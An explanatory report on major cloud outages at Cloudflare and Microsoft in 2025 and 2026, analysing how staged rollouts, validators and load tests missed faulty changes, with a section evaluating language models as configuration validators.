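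The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later, about 25 minutes after the outage began. The correction spread as quickly as the fault, so most of the outage was the 21 minutes before the reversal, which engineers spent either deciding to reverse the change or trying to do it. Cloudflare later said that in both outages its own security controls had kept staff from tools they needed.

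The fault affected only websites that were still on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's standard set of security rules. Cloudflare's account of the outage puts these at 28% of its HTTP traffic (ordinary web requests), but the later repair plan puts them at 28% of applications. These shares can be quite different, because one busy website can carry as much traffic as thousands of quiet ones.

The new proxy, which had crashed in November, was unaffected in December. Cloudflare wrote it in Rust, a programming language that requires programmers to handle the possibility of a missing value, which prevented the December mistake that had been in the old code for years. Rust couldn't prevent the November mistake because it also lets programmers handle an error by ending the program.

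Cloudflare admitted that the changes it had planned after the November outage would probably have reduced the December one, but it hadn't finished them. It froze all changes to its network while it improved its ability to reverse them.

### Code Orange and Snapstone

On 19 December 2025, Cloudflare published its repair plan, "Code Orange: Fail Small" (*Code Orange*, 2025). A Code Orange takes priority over all other work, and Cloudflare had declared one only once before. The plan aimed to release configuration gradually, make failures less harmful, and give engineers access during an emergency. Cloudflare declared the work complete on 1 May 2026 (*Code Orange*, 2026).

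Cloudflare already had a staged rollout for new program code. Each team specified how to tell whether a release was healthy, how fast to widen it and how to reverse it. A release went first to Cloudflare's employees, then to free-tier customers, then to everyone else, and the system reversed it automatically if the measurements looked wrong. Changes to settings skipped this process and went through a system named Quicksilver, which delivers a change to 90% of the servers within seconds. Cloudflare conceded in the plan that this speed is useful but "rarely necessary".

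Snapstone, the main new tool, releases settings the same way as code. It bundles a change into a package, releases the package in steps, monitors the servers' health and reverses the release if problems appear. A package can contain a data file, like the one in November, or a single switch, like the one in December. Before Snapstone, teams could release settings gradually, but many didn't because each had to build much of the tooling itself.

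In November, Cloudflare produced a new bot file every five minutes. If a gradual release took half an hour, six versions would be spreading through the network at once, and engineers would have to work out which one was causing an error. Cloudflare has some practice with this, since it made more than 50 releases in one week to Workers, its service for running customers' programs, and they often overlapped. It hasn't said how long the bot file now takes to release.

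The finished programme also looks somewhat narrower than the plan. In December 2025, Cloudflare wrote of controlling any configuration change. In May, it said that its internal changes no longer go out instantly "in most cases", and that teams can add a type of setting to Snapstone once they have identified it as risky. This leaves out settings that nobody has yet recognised as risky, which in December 2025 would probably have included turning off an internal test tool.

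According to the plan, customers' own settings also spread worldwide within seconds, but the May announcement of gradual release covers only Cloudflare's internal changes. A customer's mistake usually breaks only that customer's website, though an unusual setting could in principle trigger a hidden defect in the proxy that many customers share.

### Keeping the last good file

The second part of Code Orange covers what a program should do with data it can't use. Cloudflare now prefers to "fail stale", meaning the program rejects the new file and keeps using the last good one. If there is no earlier good file, the program follows a choice its team made in advance, either to fail open and let traffic through or to fail closed and stop it.

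Under these rules, a server that received the oversized bot file would keep using the previous version. Its bot scores would be a few minutes old, which would hardly matter. A server with no previous version would let traffic through without proper bot scores, which would admit some unwanted bots but keep the website available to people. A similar rule at Google would have kept Service Control on the previous policies when the new data contained blank fields.

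This works only if the program can detect a bad file before using it. If the bot file had the right size and format but made the model treat everyone in France as a bot, the proxy would accept it. Cloudflare would then have to rely on the health checks during the gradual release to detect that the proxy was turning away real visitors.

Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and updates the copy for free customers first. A bad release to Workers should now break a small percentage of free customers' traffic before the system reverses it. This is a sensible way to reduce the total damage, though much of the testing then happens on free customers' traffic.

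The company has a set of mandatory programming rules, called the Codex, to keep engineers from repeating mistakes. One rule bans the Rust instruction that stopped the proxies in November, except in tests and build scripts. An AI system reviews all code against the rules and sends possible violations to a person.

### Emergency access

Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so an outage of its network can lock out the people who have to repair it. Facebook had a similar problem in 2021. Before Code Orange, only a handful of Cloudflare's staff could bypass these products in an emergency, and only for a few tools.

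Cloudflare has built backup access to 18 important internal services. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 staff practised using it in a company-wide engineering drill. Wider access also increases the security risk, because an intruder could steal the account of anyone able to bypass the normal controls.

### Later incidents

It is hard to tell from outside whether these changes work, because outages on the scale of November 2025 are rare. Before that one, Cloudflare had gone more than six years without losing most of its core traffic. If such outages happened once every six years, a network with no improvements would still have about a 90% chance of avoiding one in any given seven months. A quiet period after May 2026 would therefore be only weak evidence that Code Orange worked, though smaller incidents offer some further clues.

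Two incidents occurred while work on Code Orange was still under way. On 22 January 2026, according to Cloudflare, an automated routing policy error made a router in Miami announce BGP routes that the company hadn't meant to share. The second incident was the February change that withdrew customers' address blocks. Both were faulty changes to the routing of traffic between networks, not to the proxies at the centre of Code Orange.

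Tech Times reported that some security certificates from Let's Encrypt, a free provider, went out in an unsupported arrangement from 31 May. Browsers use these certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and the fault left some visitors unable to connect. Cloudflare resolved the problem on 3 June, but the same type of fault returned on 5 June and took about another ten hours to fix. Only some sites were affected, which fits the aim of failing small, but a recurrence within days is hard to square with the promise in the Codex to keep applying past lessons. On 6 June, a hardware fault in Dallas caused 20 minutes of errors for traffic through that site, but this isn't evidence of how well Cloudflare releases settings.

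On 3 September users again reported that Cloudflare was down, and the company denied any significant disruption. International Business Times' *Cloudflare Down?* (2026) cited a tracking service that had counted 76 Cloudflare outages in 30 days. That count is of little use without knowing how severe each outage was, since another tracker's list for the same morning included a fault that lasted about a minute.

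Cloudflare had two partial failures in November 2026. On 17 November, some companies that route their staff's internet traffic through Cloudflare couldn't reach certain websites, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare One Gateway traffic unable to connect to Cloudflare domains* (2026). On 26 November, the dashboard and API, which customers use to change settings, had a partial outage, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026). Stored pages and security features kept working that day, whereas a year earlier the control plane (which manages settings) and the data plane (which handles traffic) had failed together.

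## Microsoft 365, November 2026: a defect that passed a gradual rollout

Starting in July, Microsoft gradually released the change that caused its outage of 12 and 13 November 2026. CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare all promised to release more changes in steps after their own outages. Microsoft's change caused no visible trouble for more than three months, then left most users of Exchange Online, the company's email service, unable to open their mailboxes for almost a day.

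The impact lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), though some users had partial or intermittent access. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reported that Jason Henderson, who runs the Microsoft 365 core engineering group, called it the incident with the greatest customer impact in Exchange Online's history.

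### Three conditions on one day

The fault was in Microsoft 365's gateway servers, which stand between users and many of the services. In July Microsoft wrote a fix for an earlier problem on these servers, and the fix introduced a new defect. In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) calls this a latent Windows defect specific to a configuration that Exchange Online uses. Ordinary Windows computers didn't have the defect.

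Three conditions triggered the defect. One began when a routing fault in the eastern United States made connections to Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, time out. Microsoft has two independent gateway systems of different design so that services can move from one to the other. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, automation moved Teams to the primary gateway, which also serves Exchange Online. Although the fault was regional, the automation moved Teams traffic from the whole world, according to Clubic's *Après la panne d’Outlook Microsoft confirme que certains e-mails ne sont jamais*.

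Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also offline. Microsoft first blamed an unrelated issue from the previous day, but in its final report attributed the reduction to planned maintenance. IBTimes UK reported that Microsoft was deploying the latest version of the service at the time. If so, the routine rollout of a newer release helped expose the defect in an older one.

The last condition was met when North American traffic reached its daily peak, about 15 hours after Teams moved. A few servers in some regions had failed during those hours, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*. In hindsight these failures were a warning, but isolated failures are common in a large fleet of servers.

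### Many cores waiting for one lock

A modern processor has several cores that can work on different tasks at the same time. If two cores change the same list at once, they can corrupt it, so programmers protect the list with a lock that only one core can hold at a time. AWS's Enactors used locks between programs in different data centres, but this lock was inside a single computer. Lock contention occurs when many tasks need the same lock and spend much of their time waiting for it.

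A simplified calculation explains why extra cores can make this worse. Suppose a server has N cores, each new connection takes t seconds of a core's time, and the core must hold the lock for s of those seconds. The cores could together handle N / t connections per second, but the lock lets through at most 1 / s. The lock becomes the bottleneck when

N / t > 1 / s, or equivalently N > t / s.

With made-up values of 100 microseconds for t and 5 for s, that happens above 20 cores. An old server with 16 cores can handle 160,000 connections per second, which is below the lock's limit of 200,000. A new server with 64 cores has the processing power for 640,000, but the lock limits it to 200,000.

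Beyond that limit, requests pile up and occupy memory. Waiting cores may keep checking whether the lock is free, which uses processor time without completing any work. Passing the lock among many cores can also take longer. If the slower handoff raised s from 5 to 10 microseconds, the limit would fall to 100,000 connections per second, and the new server would do worse than the old one. On Microsoft's gateway, contention in the Windows process that handles incoming connections used up processor time and memory until the servers stopped responding.

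Microsoft's load tests missed the problem because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores. Charles Lamanna, the executive vice-president for Copilot, Agents and Platform, acknowledged this in a statement quoted by ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). In the example, a test on the 16-core server would run out of processing power before it reached the lock's limit, so engineers would see an ordinary overloaded machine. The tests also used different traffic from that on 12 November.

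The same example can show why no single condition was enough. Its 14% figure comes from Microsoft, but the example assumes that every server has 64 cores, that Teams adds 20% to the traffic, and that the remaining servers share the load equally.

| Situation | Connections per server per second | Over the limit of 200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal peak | 150,000 | No |
| Peak, with 14% of capacity offline | 174,000 | No |
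| Peak, with Teams traffic added | 180,000 | No |
| Quiet hours, with both | 140,000 | No |
| Peak, with both | 209,000 | Yes |

### What the gradual rollout could have caught

A staged rollout shows engineers how a change behaves under the conditions that occur during the rollout. Microsoft's process could have caught a fix that crashed servers immediately or slowed them down on a normal working day. It had little chance of catching one that caused problems only under an unusual load, and another month of rollout wouldn't have helped unless the same conditions had happened to coincide in that month.

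Comparing changed machines with unchanged ones, as Meta does, wouldn't have revealed the defect either, because both groups would have looked healthy in July, and by November no unchanged machines were left to compare.

A more demanding rollout might have caught the defect. Engineers can send a few newly changed servers much more traffic than usual and watch how they fail, with other servers ready to take over. In the example above, a 64-core server given 210,000 connections per second would have frozen in July, with almost no effect on users.

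The outage is therefore good evidence against relying on staged rollout alone, though it does little to show that staging is useless. Faults that a rollout catches early rarely become news, so nobody can tell from a list of outages how many others staging prevented.

### How the failure spread

When a gateway server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic management sends its users to healthy servers. This happens often, and users usually don't notice. On 12 November, the redirected traffic increased the load on the remaining servers and made them more likely to hit the same defect.

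If the example starts with 100 servers, 14 are offline and each of the other 86 receives 209,000 connections per second. When six more freeze, the load on each of the remaining 80 rises to 225,000. When only 20 are left, each receives 900,000, six times the normal peak. Microsoft's real cascade reached its worst point in less than two hours.

Lamanna said that more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive at that point. According to El Cronista (2026) and IBTimes UK, the final report applies this figure to servers in North America. The narrower claim is probably more accurate, since Microsoft had more time to check it.

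Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of isolated groups of servers, called capacity units, so that a failure in one shouldn't spread to others. The isolation failed "due to a separate issue", which Lamanna didn't describe, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Once North America had no capacity left, traffic moved to other regions and the disruption became global. Every region had the July fix by then. If the rollout had still been under way, some of the servers receiving this traffic would have had the old code, and the cascade might have stopped there.

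Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office apps recovered earlier because they could switch to the other gateway, which had a different design and so was unlikely to share the defect. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Exchange Online needed the other gateway most, but Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports that it couldn't switch.

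### Five steps for each server

Microsoft's engineers received a high-priority alert at about 16:20 UTC. They took three hours to establish that the number of users hadn't risen and that the extra load came from missing servers. By 22:00 they had restarted many servers and tried to bypass the components they suspected, without success. At about 00:30, eight hours after the outage began, they found that competing processes were blocking connections.

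Engineers also had difficulty coordinating. They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, according to internal memos that Reuters reviewed and IBTimes UK summarised. In one memo, Amanda Silver, a corporate vice-president, described a "fog of war" in which diagnostic data was scattered across several systems and nobody could easily track which explanations colleagues had already ruled out. Microsoft plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse such data.

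After finding the cause, the engineers still had no quick way to remove it. An ordinary rollback wouldn't have helped, because the defect had been there since July and the previous version presumably contained it too. Going back to a version from June would have removed months of unrelated changes, possibly including security fixes. Lamanna said the company's feature flags couldn't quickly reverse the change either.

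The engineers instead wrote an update that restored the older connection-handling code. (This was a rollback in effect, although IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that rolling back the code didn't solve the problem.) El Cronista lists what they then had to do for each server:

1. Take the server out of service.
2. Restart it, because it had stopped responding.
3. Install the update.
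4. Restart it again so that the update took effect.
5. Return it to the pool of working servers.

A server that returned to service too early froze again under the waiting traffic, a problem similar to the congestive collapse at AWS. Microsoft's automated recovery wasn't built for a failure this broad. The engineers therefore repaired large blocks of servers together, in some cases more than half a region, and restored traffic gradually. Updating so many machines at once was risky, but the restored code had a long record of working and most of the servers were already unusable.

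At 07:20 UTC on 13 November, the repair was in place on part of the capacity. The service began to stabilise around 10:00, and the impact ended at 16:10. Each of these servers needed new software and two restarts, whereas Microsoft's routers had largely recovered by themselves in its 2023 outage.

### The first explanation and the final report

In its first public explanation, quoted by IBTimes Australia, Microsoft blamed "an issue during an earlier network capacity upgrade" that surfaced after a recent network change. The order of events was roughly right, since a recent change had exposed an older fault. But "capacity upgrade" suggests new equipment, whereas the final report describes a software fix. This is a guess, but the phrase may have referred to the newer servers with more cores, where contention was worst.

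In the same post, Microsoft said that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI", and its final report again ruled out a cyberattack and AI tooling as causes. This is the company's own account, and it has an interest in clearing AI tools because it sells them to programmers and engineers. Still, the explanation doesn't require AI involvement, since programmers have made locking mistakes for decades and automatic failover is much older than AI agents.

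### Hospitals, police and missing email

About 430 million people use Microsoft 365, and users in more than 70 countries reported problems. In Britain, the outage affected hundreds of National Health Service hospitals, GP practices and community services. Some of these services cancelled operations, and some staff went back to paper records. The outage also disrupted urgent referrals, including those for suspected cancer. Unity Health Toronto, a hospital group in Canada, declared a code grey, its signal for an infrastructure failure.

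Some British police forces had trouble with email and online crime reports, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. The National Police Chiefs' Council told people with urgent concerns to phone. Elsewhere, law enforcement agencies struggled to process bail payments, and courts in Singapore and the Philippines reported problems. Three Indian airlines had difficulty answering passengers' emails.

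Anderson Economic Group estimated losses of about $7 billion. If that covers the whole world, it comes to roughly $16 per user, which is plausible for a day without email. The figure is for economic losses, not insured losses. Many insurance policies have an eight-hour waiting period, but it would have excluded fewer claims here than in a short outage.

Several pages into its final report, as Clubic noticed, Microsoft admitted that some delayed messages had expired. They were addressed to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days, and the senders received failure notices. Microsoft had stated at the top of the report that no email had been lost, and Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026) repeated this. Microsoft had extended the time it keeps trying to deliver a message from 24 to 48 hours, and it found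 no permanently lost business email.

The outage also weakened protection against malicious email. Microsoft's security service was slower to remove dangerous messages from inboxes because it lacked current threat information. Depending on their employer's settings, some people who clicked a link saw a button that let them skip the safety check.

### Microsoft's repairs and its one-hour target

Microsoft plans to limit Teams failovers to the affected region by the end of 2026, a change that would have removed much of the extra load on 12 November. It plans to divide the gateway's capacity into separate pools for different services in the first quarter of 2027. A surge in Teams traffic could then no longer exhaust the servers that handle email, but a busy service would be less able to use another service's spare capacity.

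Microsoft will also load-test its newest many-core servers with more realistic traffic, according to IT之家's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026). This is the most direct remedy for the missed defect. Other planned changes would speed up large recoveries and protect returning servers from overload. Microsoft took about 20 minutes to send its first notice to customers, and it wants to automate these notifications.

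Microsoft could complete its list and still have a similar outage, because engineers can test only the combinations of hardware and traffic that they think of, and a different combination may trigger another latent defect. Windows Central is therefore too optimistic in saying that such outages shouldn't happen again if Microsoft completes the list.

Microsoft also aims to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour. Separately, Henderson wants urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe deployment worldwide within an hour, but one recent urgent fix took five or six days to reach every server. An hour is enough time to notice that an update crashes computers, as CrowdStrike's did, but a rollout that short would miss the daily traffic peak unless it happened to coincide with it. Microsoft would therefore have to find any defect that appears only under heavy load before the rollout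 begins.

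## Why the automated checks approved the faulty changes

Engineers usually write configuration validators by hand, and a large system can have thousands of settings, each with its own format, limits and effects on other settings. *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites studies which found that even mature software projects leave many settings unchecked. But few of these outages were caused by a complete lack of checks. At Facebook, CrowdStrike, AWS and Microsoft, a relevant check or test existed and didn't stop the fault.

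### How a check can give the wrong answer

Facebook says a bug kept its audit tool from blocking the dangerous command. This type of fault is hard to notice because a tool that has stopped working looks the same as one that has had nothing to refuse. Operators can look for it by regularly giving the tool a command it must refuse, in a setup where the command cannot run.

CrowdStrike's validator relied on a description that listed 21 inputs for the program that would read the rules, when the program had only 20. CrowdStrike first blamed a bug in the validator, which is a little misleading, because a bug-free validator using the same description would also have approved the file.

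At AWS, the check correctly approved a DNS plan as new, but the plan was out of date by the time the program installed it, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. Checking again just before installation shortens the gap between the check and the installation. To eliminate the gap, the system has to compare and write in one indivisible step, so that it installs a plan only if the plan in use at that instant is older.

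Microsoft's load tests before its 2026 email outage ran under the wrong conditions, with unrepresentative traffic and mostly weaker machines, as ITPro reported.

In November 2025, Cloudflare's proxy detected that its bot file was too large and stopped, but it was already handling customers' traffic. The same check on a spare machine would not have disrupted that traffic.

Two October 2025 outages of Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service, show two more ways a faulty change can get past automated checks. In one, engineers bypassed a check that had worked. In the other, the check finished before the fault appeared.

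### Azure Front Door, October 2025

Azure Front Door does much the same job as Cloudflare. It receives requests for customers' websites at more than 210 locations around the world, filters out attacks and passes the rest on. Many of Microsoft's own services depend on it too.

When a customer changes a setting, the control plane translates it into metadata that the servers can read. A protection system called ConfigShield then releases the metadata in stages and continues only while errors and delays on the servers stay within strict limits. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) gives Microsoft's account of how the faulty changes behind both outages got past ConfigShield.

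On 7 October, a customer's change triggered a defect in the control plane, which produced metadata that the servers couldn't handle. The protection system, ConfigShield, blocked the metadata. Two days later, engineers cleaning up the stuck data by hand bypassed ConfigShield, and the bad metadata moved on to the next stage. It crashed servers at some sites, reducing availability by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa.

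The global outage on 29 October disrupted Microsoft 365, Xbox Live, the Azure Portal (the website where customers manage their Azure systems) and thousands of customers' sites, according to InfoQ (2025). ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) confirms from outside measurements that the problem was worldwide and lasted several hours.

In its preliminary review, which the software company Netwrix copied to its own status page, Microsoft blamed a software defect that let a faulty deployment "bypass safety validations". Microsoft later corrected this explanation. According to its final review, which Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025) reproduces from another customer's status page, the metadata went through every stage of the protection system on 29 October and passed. Closing a bypass would therefore not have prevented the outage.

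The customer's changes were valid, but two versions of Microsoft's control plane processed them one after the other, and together they produced metadata that exposed a latent defect in the servers. Microsoft releases new versions of this software over two to three weeks, so different versions presumably coexist fairly often. Its pre-release tests didn't cover every feature across versions.

Each server handled a new configuration in four steps:

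1. A master process loaded the configuration.
2. Worker processes, which carry customers' traffic, began using it for new requests and finished old requests with the old one.
3. The server reported success.
4. The master process deleted the old data once nothing was using it.

The defect was in the fourth step. A program can check whether something is safe to delete by counting how many other parts still refer to it, and Microsoft's code for this count had a bug. About five minutes after the configuration arrived, and long after the server had reported success, the deletion ran in the background and crashed the master process.

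| Time on 29 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | A customer's change produces the faulty metadata. |
| 15:36 | The metadata reaches a pre-production stage. |
| 15:39 | Most sites have it. |
| 15:41 | The first servers crash. |
| 15:43 | The protection system detects the crashes and blocks all further changes. |
| 15:45 | The crashes have spread to all sites. |
| 15:48 | Monitoring alerts lead engineers to start investigating. |
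| 17:40 | Engineers begin sending out a repaired configuration. |
| 18:30 | Some customers' service starts to improve. |
| 00:05 (30 October) | Service is back to normal. |

ConfigShield waited about one minute between stages. It also rechecked the earlier stages each time, so it could have caught the fault at any point before the metadata had spread widely. It had about three minutes, from 15:36 to 15:39, and the fault needed five. In general, a staged rollout can contain a fault only if

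time from the first stage to wide release > time the fault takes to appear.

The same three minutes also spoiled the main means of recovery. After a successful rollout, the system saves a "last known good" configuration, to which it can return automatically. It counted this rollout as successful, so it saved the faulty metadata in that copy.

Engineers therefore couldn't restore the latest copy, and according to the review, they decided against older ones for the sake of stability. An older copy would presumably have undone other customers' recent changes. From 17:10 they removed the faulty data from the latest copy by hand. Every crashed master process then had to reload hundreds of thousands of customers' configurations from scratch, which took about four and a half hours. The whole outage lasted 8 hours and 24 minutes, less than the "nearly nine-hour" disruption InfoQ reported.

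Microsoft has fixed both defects and now makes each server finish all four steps before it reports success. Tiwari and colleagues say that each stage will now expose incompatible metadata within ten seconds. That is plausible for faults in processing the metadata, but not for a fault that appears only when a particular type of customer traffic arrives. Worker processes can now keep using their last good configuration if the master process crashes.

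Some of these safety measures blocked or delayed customers' own changes. Microsoft blocked customers' configuration changes until 5 November, so a website under attack could have gone a week without being able to add a firewall rule. Extra stages and longer waits then increased the time a change took to spread from 5–10 minutes to about 45. Microsoft now tells customers to allow up to 20 minutes, or about 40 for two changes in a row.

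A similar mistake occurred in another Microsoft product eleven months later. ExpressRoute gateways connect companies' own networks to Azure, and Microsoft updates redundant gateways one at a time so that one is always working. On 30 September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, the health check counted restarting gateways as healthy before they had recovered their routes. The updater moved on to the second gateway while the first was still unusable, and some customers lost their connection. After about 30 minutes, their gateways switched to an older working configuration they had saved. Microsoft expects to finish improving the health check in March 2027.

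### What a clean record is worth

Engineers also trust a type of change because it has worked before. CrowdStrike released its July 2024 rules partly because four earlier releases of the same type had worked.

Four successes are very little evidence. Suppose each release has the same probability p of failing, and the releases don't affect one another. The probability that n releases in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

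(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Statisticians call the result a 95% upper confidence bound.

| Successes without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Four successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 53%, though the actual rate may have been much lower. For larger numbers, dividing 3 by the number of successes gives roughly the highest failure rate that the record can't rule out. Even 300 successes aren't very reassuring for a company that makes 1,000 changes a day, because the failure rate could still be 1%, or ten failures a day.

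The calculation also overstates the evidence in CrowdStrike's favor, because it assumes that every release tested the part that might fail. None of the four releases used field 21, so their success put no upper bound on the probability of this fault.

Before the 2026 email outage, Microsoft had seen no visible harm in more than three months of use. If each of about 100 days counts as a trial, the upper bound on the daily risk is about 3%. However, that bound doesn't cover days when extra Teams traffic, reduced capacity and the North American peak coincided, because there had apparently been none. Similarly, Cloudflare's engineers had used their killswitch many times before December 2025, but never on the type of rule that broke it.

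A more useful record would list the conditions that each successful release covered. Before relying on 300 good releases, an engineer would want to know how many used the same fields, rule types and combination of versions as the next one. If none did, the next release needs as much caution as a first release.

### Several checks with the same blind spot

Operators often respond to an outage by adding another check. This works very well if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. For example, if each of three checks misses 10% of bad changes, the probability that a bad change gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

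Now suppose all three rely on the same false assumption, and 5% of bad changes are bad precisely because it is false. All three checks miss those. If each still misses 10% overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the other bad changes, and the probability of getting past all three is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05.

That is once in 20, about fifty times as often, though each check on its own is as good as before. A fourth check that makes the same assumption would hardly change the result.

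CrowdStrike's checks had nearly the same blind spot. Its tests and earlier releases never required a real value in field 21, and its validator was written on the assumption that the field had one. A human reviewer who consulted the same definitions file would also have counted 21 inputs and approved the rule. AI agents that review one another's changes could share a blind spot in the same way.

At Azure Front Door, every stage of the rollout relied on the assumption that a bad configuration would do visible harm within a few minutes. The system relied on the same assumption when it saved the new configuration as the last known good one, so the backup could contain the same fault. A copy kept unchanged for a day would have protected Microsoft better. Microsoft has since moved some of its most important services to a separate set of servers that run on a day-old configuration, which protects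 them from any fault that appears within the day.

Checks are less likely to fail together if they use different evidence. A validator can read the file, a test machine can run it, and the program can block reads past the end of a list. An error in CrowdStrike's definitions file could cause the validator to approve a faulty file, but it would not affect the other two checks.

### Testing settings in the program that will read them

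The most direct way to avoid relying on a wrong description is to test the new settings on the real program. Microsoft now does this on every Azure Front Door server with a process called Food Taster.

Food Taster receives each new configuration first, processes it fully and reports whether it loaded safely. If it did, the master process loads the configuration, and then the workers do. Food Taster handles no customer traffic, and if it crashes, the server keeps the old configuration and customers notice nothing. Tiwari and colleagues expected to have it running worldwide in January 2026, and Microsoft has since confirmed that it was introduced. Microsoft's two posts describe the design but don't give the number of bad configurations it has stopped, so the case for it still rests on reasoning about the design.

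Food Taster would probably have caught something like Cloudflare's oversized bot file, which broke the new proxy when it tried to load it. It might not have caught CrowdStrike's rules, because the file loaded normally and the crash came only at the next named-pipe event. Cloudflare's December fault also appeared only when a request reached the disabled rule. To catch such faults, a test process must handle realistic events as well as load settings. It's unclear whether Food Taster would have caught Google's blank policy fields, because Google hasn't explained whether reading the policy was enough to crash the program or whether a customer's request also had to arrive.

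Fuzz testing, in which a program generates large numbers of random or deliberately malformed inputs, can supply some of the variety that hand-written tests lack. By August 2024, CrowdStrike had fuzz-tested the faulty Template Type and was extending the method to others. The earlier test cases had missed the crash because a person had chosen their data. If a fuzzer had chosen between a wildcard and a real pattern for field 21 with equal probability, the chance of ten rules in a row having a wildcard there would have been 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. The fuzzer would almost certainly have found the crash in seconds, provided that it ran the rules in the real interpreter with suitable events.

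The Azure Front Door fault would have been harder to find this way because it required a particular sequence of valid changes across two versions. If there were 20 possible operations, to take a made-up number, there would be 20⁴ = 160,000 sequences of four. The switch between versions could come after the first, second or third operation, which makes 480,000 combinations. A computer could try that many, but the number of sequences grows twentyfold with each further operation. Microsoft planned to finish both its fuzz testing and its new cross-version tests by February 2026.

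### Checking a network before changing it

Operators can use network verification to check a change to a worldwide network, since they can't easily test it on a spare copy. A program reads the settings of all the routers, calculates where each would send traffic, and compares the result with rules that must always hold. One rule might be that every data centre can reach every other, even if any single cable fails.

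The program can check every address without simulating every message. The older type of internet address alone allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, destinations, but routers treat large blocks of them identically, so the program can group them and check each group once. If a rule holds for every group, it holds for every address, at least in the model. This is a big advantage over ordinary testing, which covers only the examples someone has chosen.

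To block Facebook's 2021 command, the tool would have needed a rule against disconnecting all data centres at once, which is easy to write, and an accurate prediction of what the command would do. Facebook's engineers evidently expected it to do something else. The Microsoft outage of January 2023 shows this difficulty more clearly, because the command's effect depended on the router's manufacturer. A check based on a model without that difference would have approved the change, for much the same reason that CrowdStrike's validator approved its file. Meta's simulated network and the emulator in Microsoft's procedures are therefore only as reliable as their models of the real equipment.

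### Language models as validators

Language models could reduce the work of writing rules by hand, because they are trained on large amounts of documentation and public configuration files. Lian and colleagues built a system called Ciri to measure how well this works. Ciri gives a model the file or proposed change, a few examples of good and bad settings, and, where available, code that uses the setting, then prompts it to identify and explain any errors.

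Ciri sends a language model the same question several times and uses the most common answer. It also rejects inconsistent responses, such as one that reports no error but names a faulty setting. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on ten widely used open-source systems.

Ciri, using Claude 3 Opus, found 45 of 51 real misconfigurations, more than recent conventional tools. It wrongly approved the other six, or 12%. The sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 24%, even if the 51 cases are typical. Claude 3 Opus is now more than two years old, and newer models may well do better.

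Some mistakes were simple. In one early example, the file listed the permitted values for a setting, but GPT-3.5 Turbo approved a value that wasn't among them. In another, it rejected a correct value of 0.01, probably because the description implied a percentage from 0 to 100 when the software expected a fraction from 0 to 1.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps only with mistakes that vary. If the model answers wrongly at random 20% of the time, a majority vote of three reduces the error rate to about 10%. If it has learned something false about a setting, it will probably give the same wrong answer every time, and the vote won't correct it.

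Ciri's results would probably not carry over to the outages in this history. It had trouble with settings that depend on one another and settings whose validity changes between software versions, and a mismatch between versions broke Azure Front Door. It was also biased by how popular a setting was. A cloud company's internal settings may not appear in public training data, so a model could do worse on them than on those of well-known open-source software, although Ciri's examples and code excerpts might partly compensate.

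Lian and colleagues tested settings that broke explicit rules, but not settings that trigger bugs in a program. CrowdStrike's rule, Cloudflare's killswitch and the customer's changes at Azure Front Door all triggered latent bugs. A model that reads only the settings might find nothing wrong, because the fault was in the program. It would have a better chance of finding the fault if it also read the relevant code.

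False alarms are a problem too. Suppose 10 of 10,000 changes are bad, and a validator catches 9 of them but also wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. About 200 of its 209 alarms will be false, and engineers will soon look for ways around it. A language model would therefore be more useful as an extra reviewer, whose warnings a person or a test can follow up, than as a gate that blocks or approves changes by itself.

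### The bad changes that nobody hears about

These outages may make validators look less reliable than they are. As with staged rollouts, a list of outages leaves out the successes, so validators would appear to fail every time even if they stopped 99.9% of faulty changes. Microsoft did describe ConfigShield's success on 7 October 2025, but only because engineers undid it two days later.

This is a good argument for keeping validators, and nothing in these outages suggests that any of the companies would have been safer without them. It is weaker evidence that existing validators are good enough, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose a validator stops 990 of 1,000 bad changes, mostly typing errors that would each have broken one customer's website. If each of the ten it misses does a thousand times as much damage, the validator has stopped 99% of the mistakes but only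 about 9% of the harm. The real proportions are unknown, but operators could help by publishing how many changes their checks reject and what a sample of those would have done if deployed.

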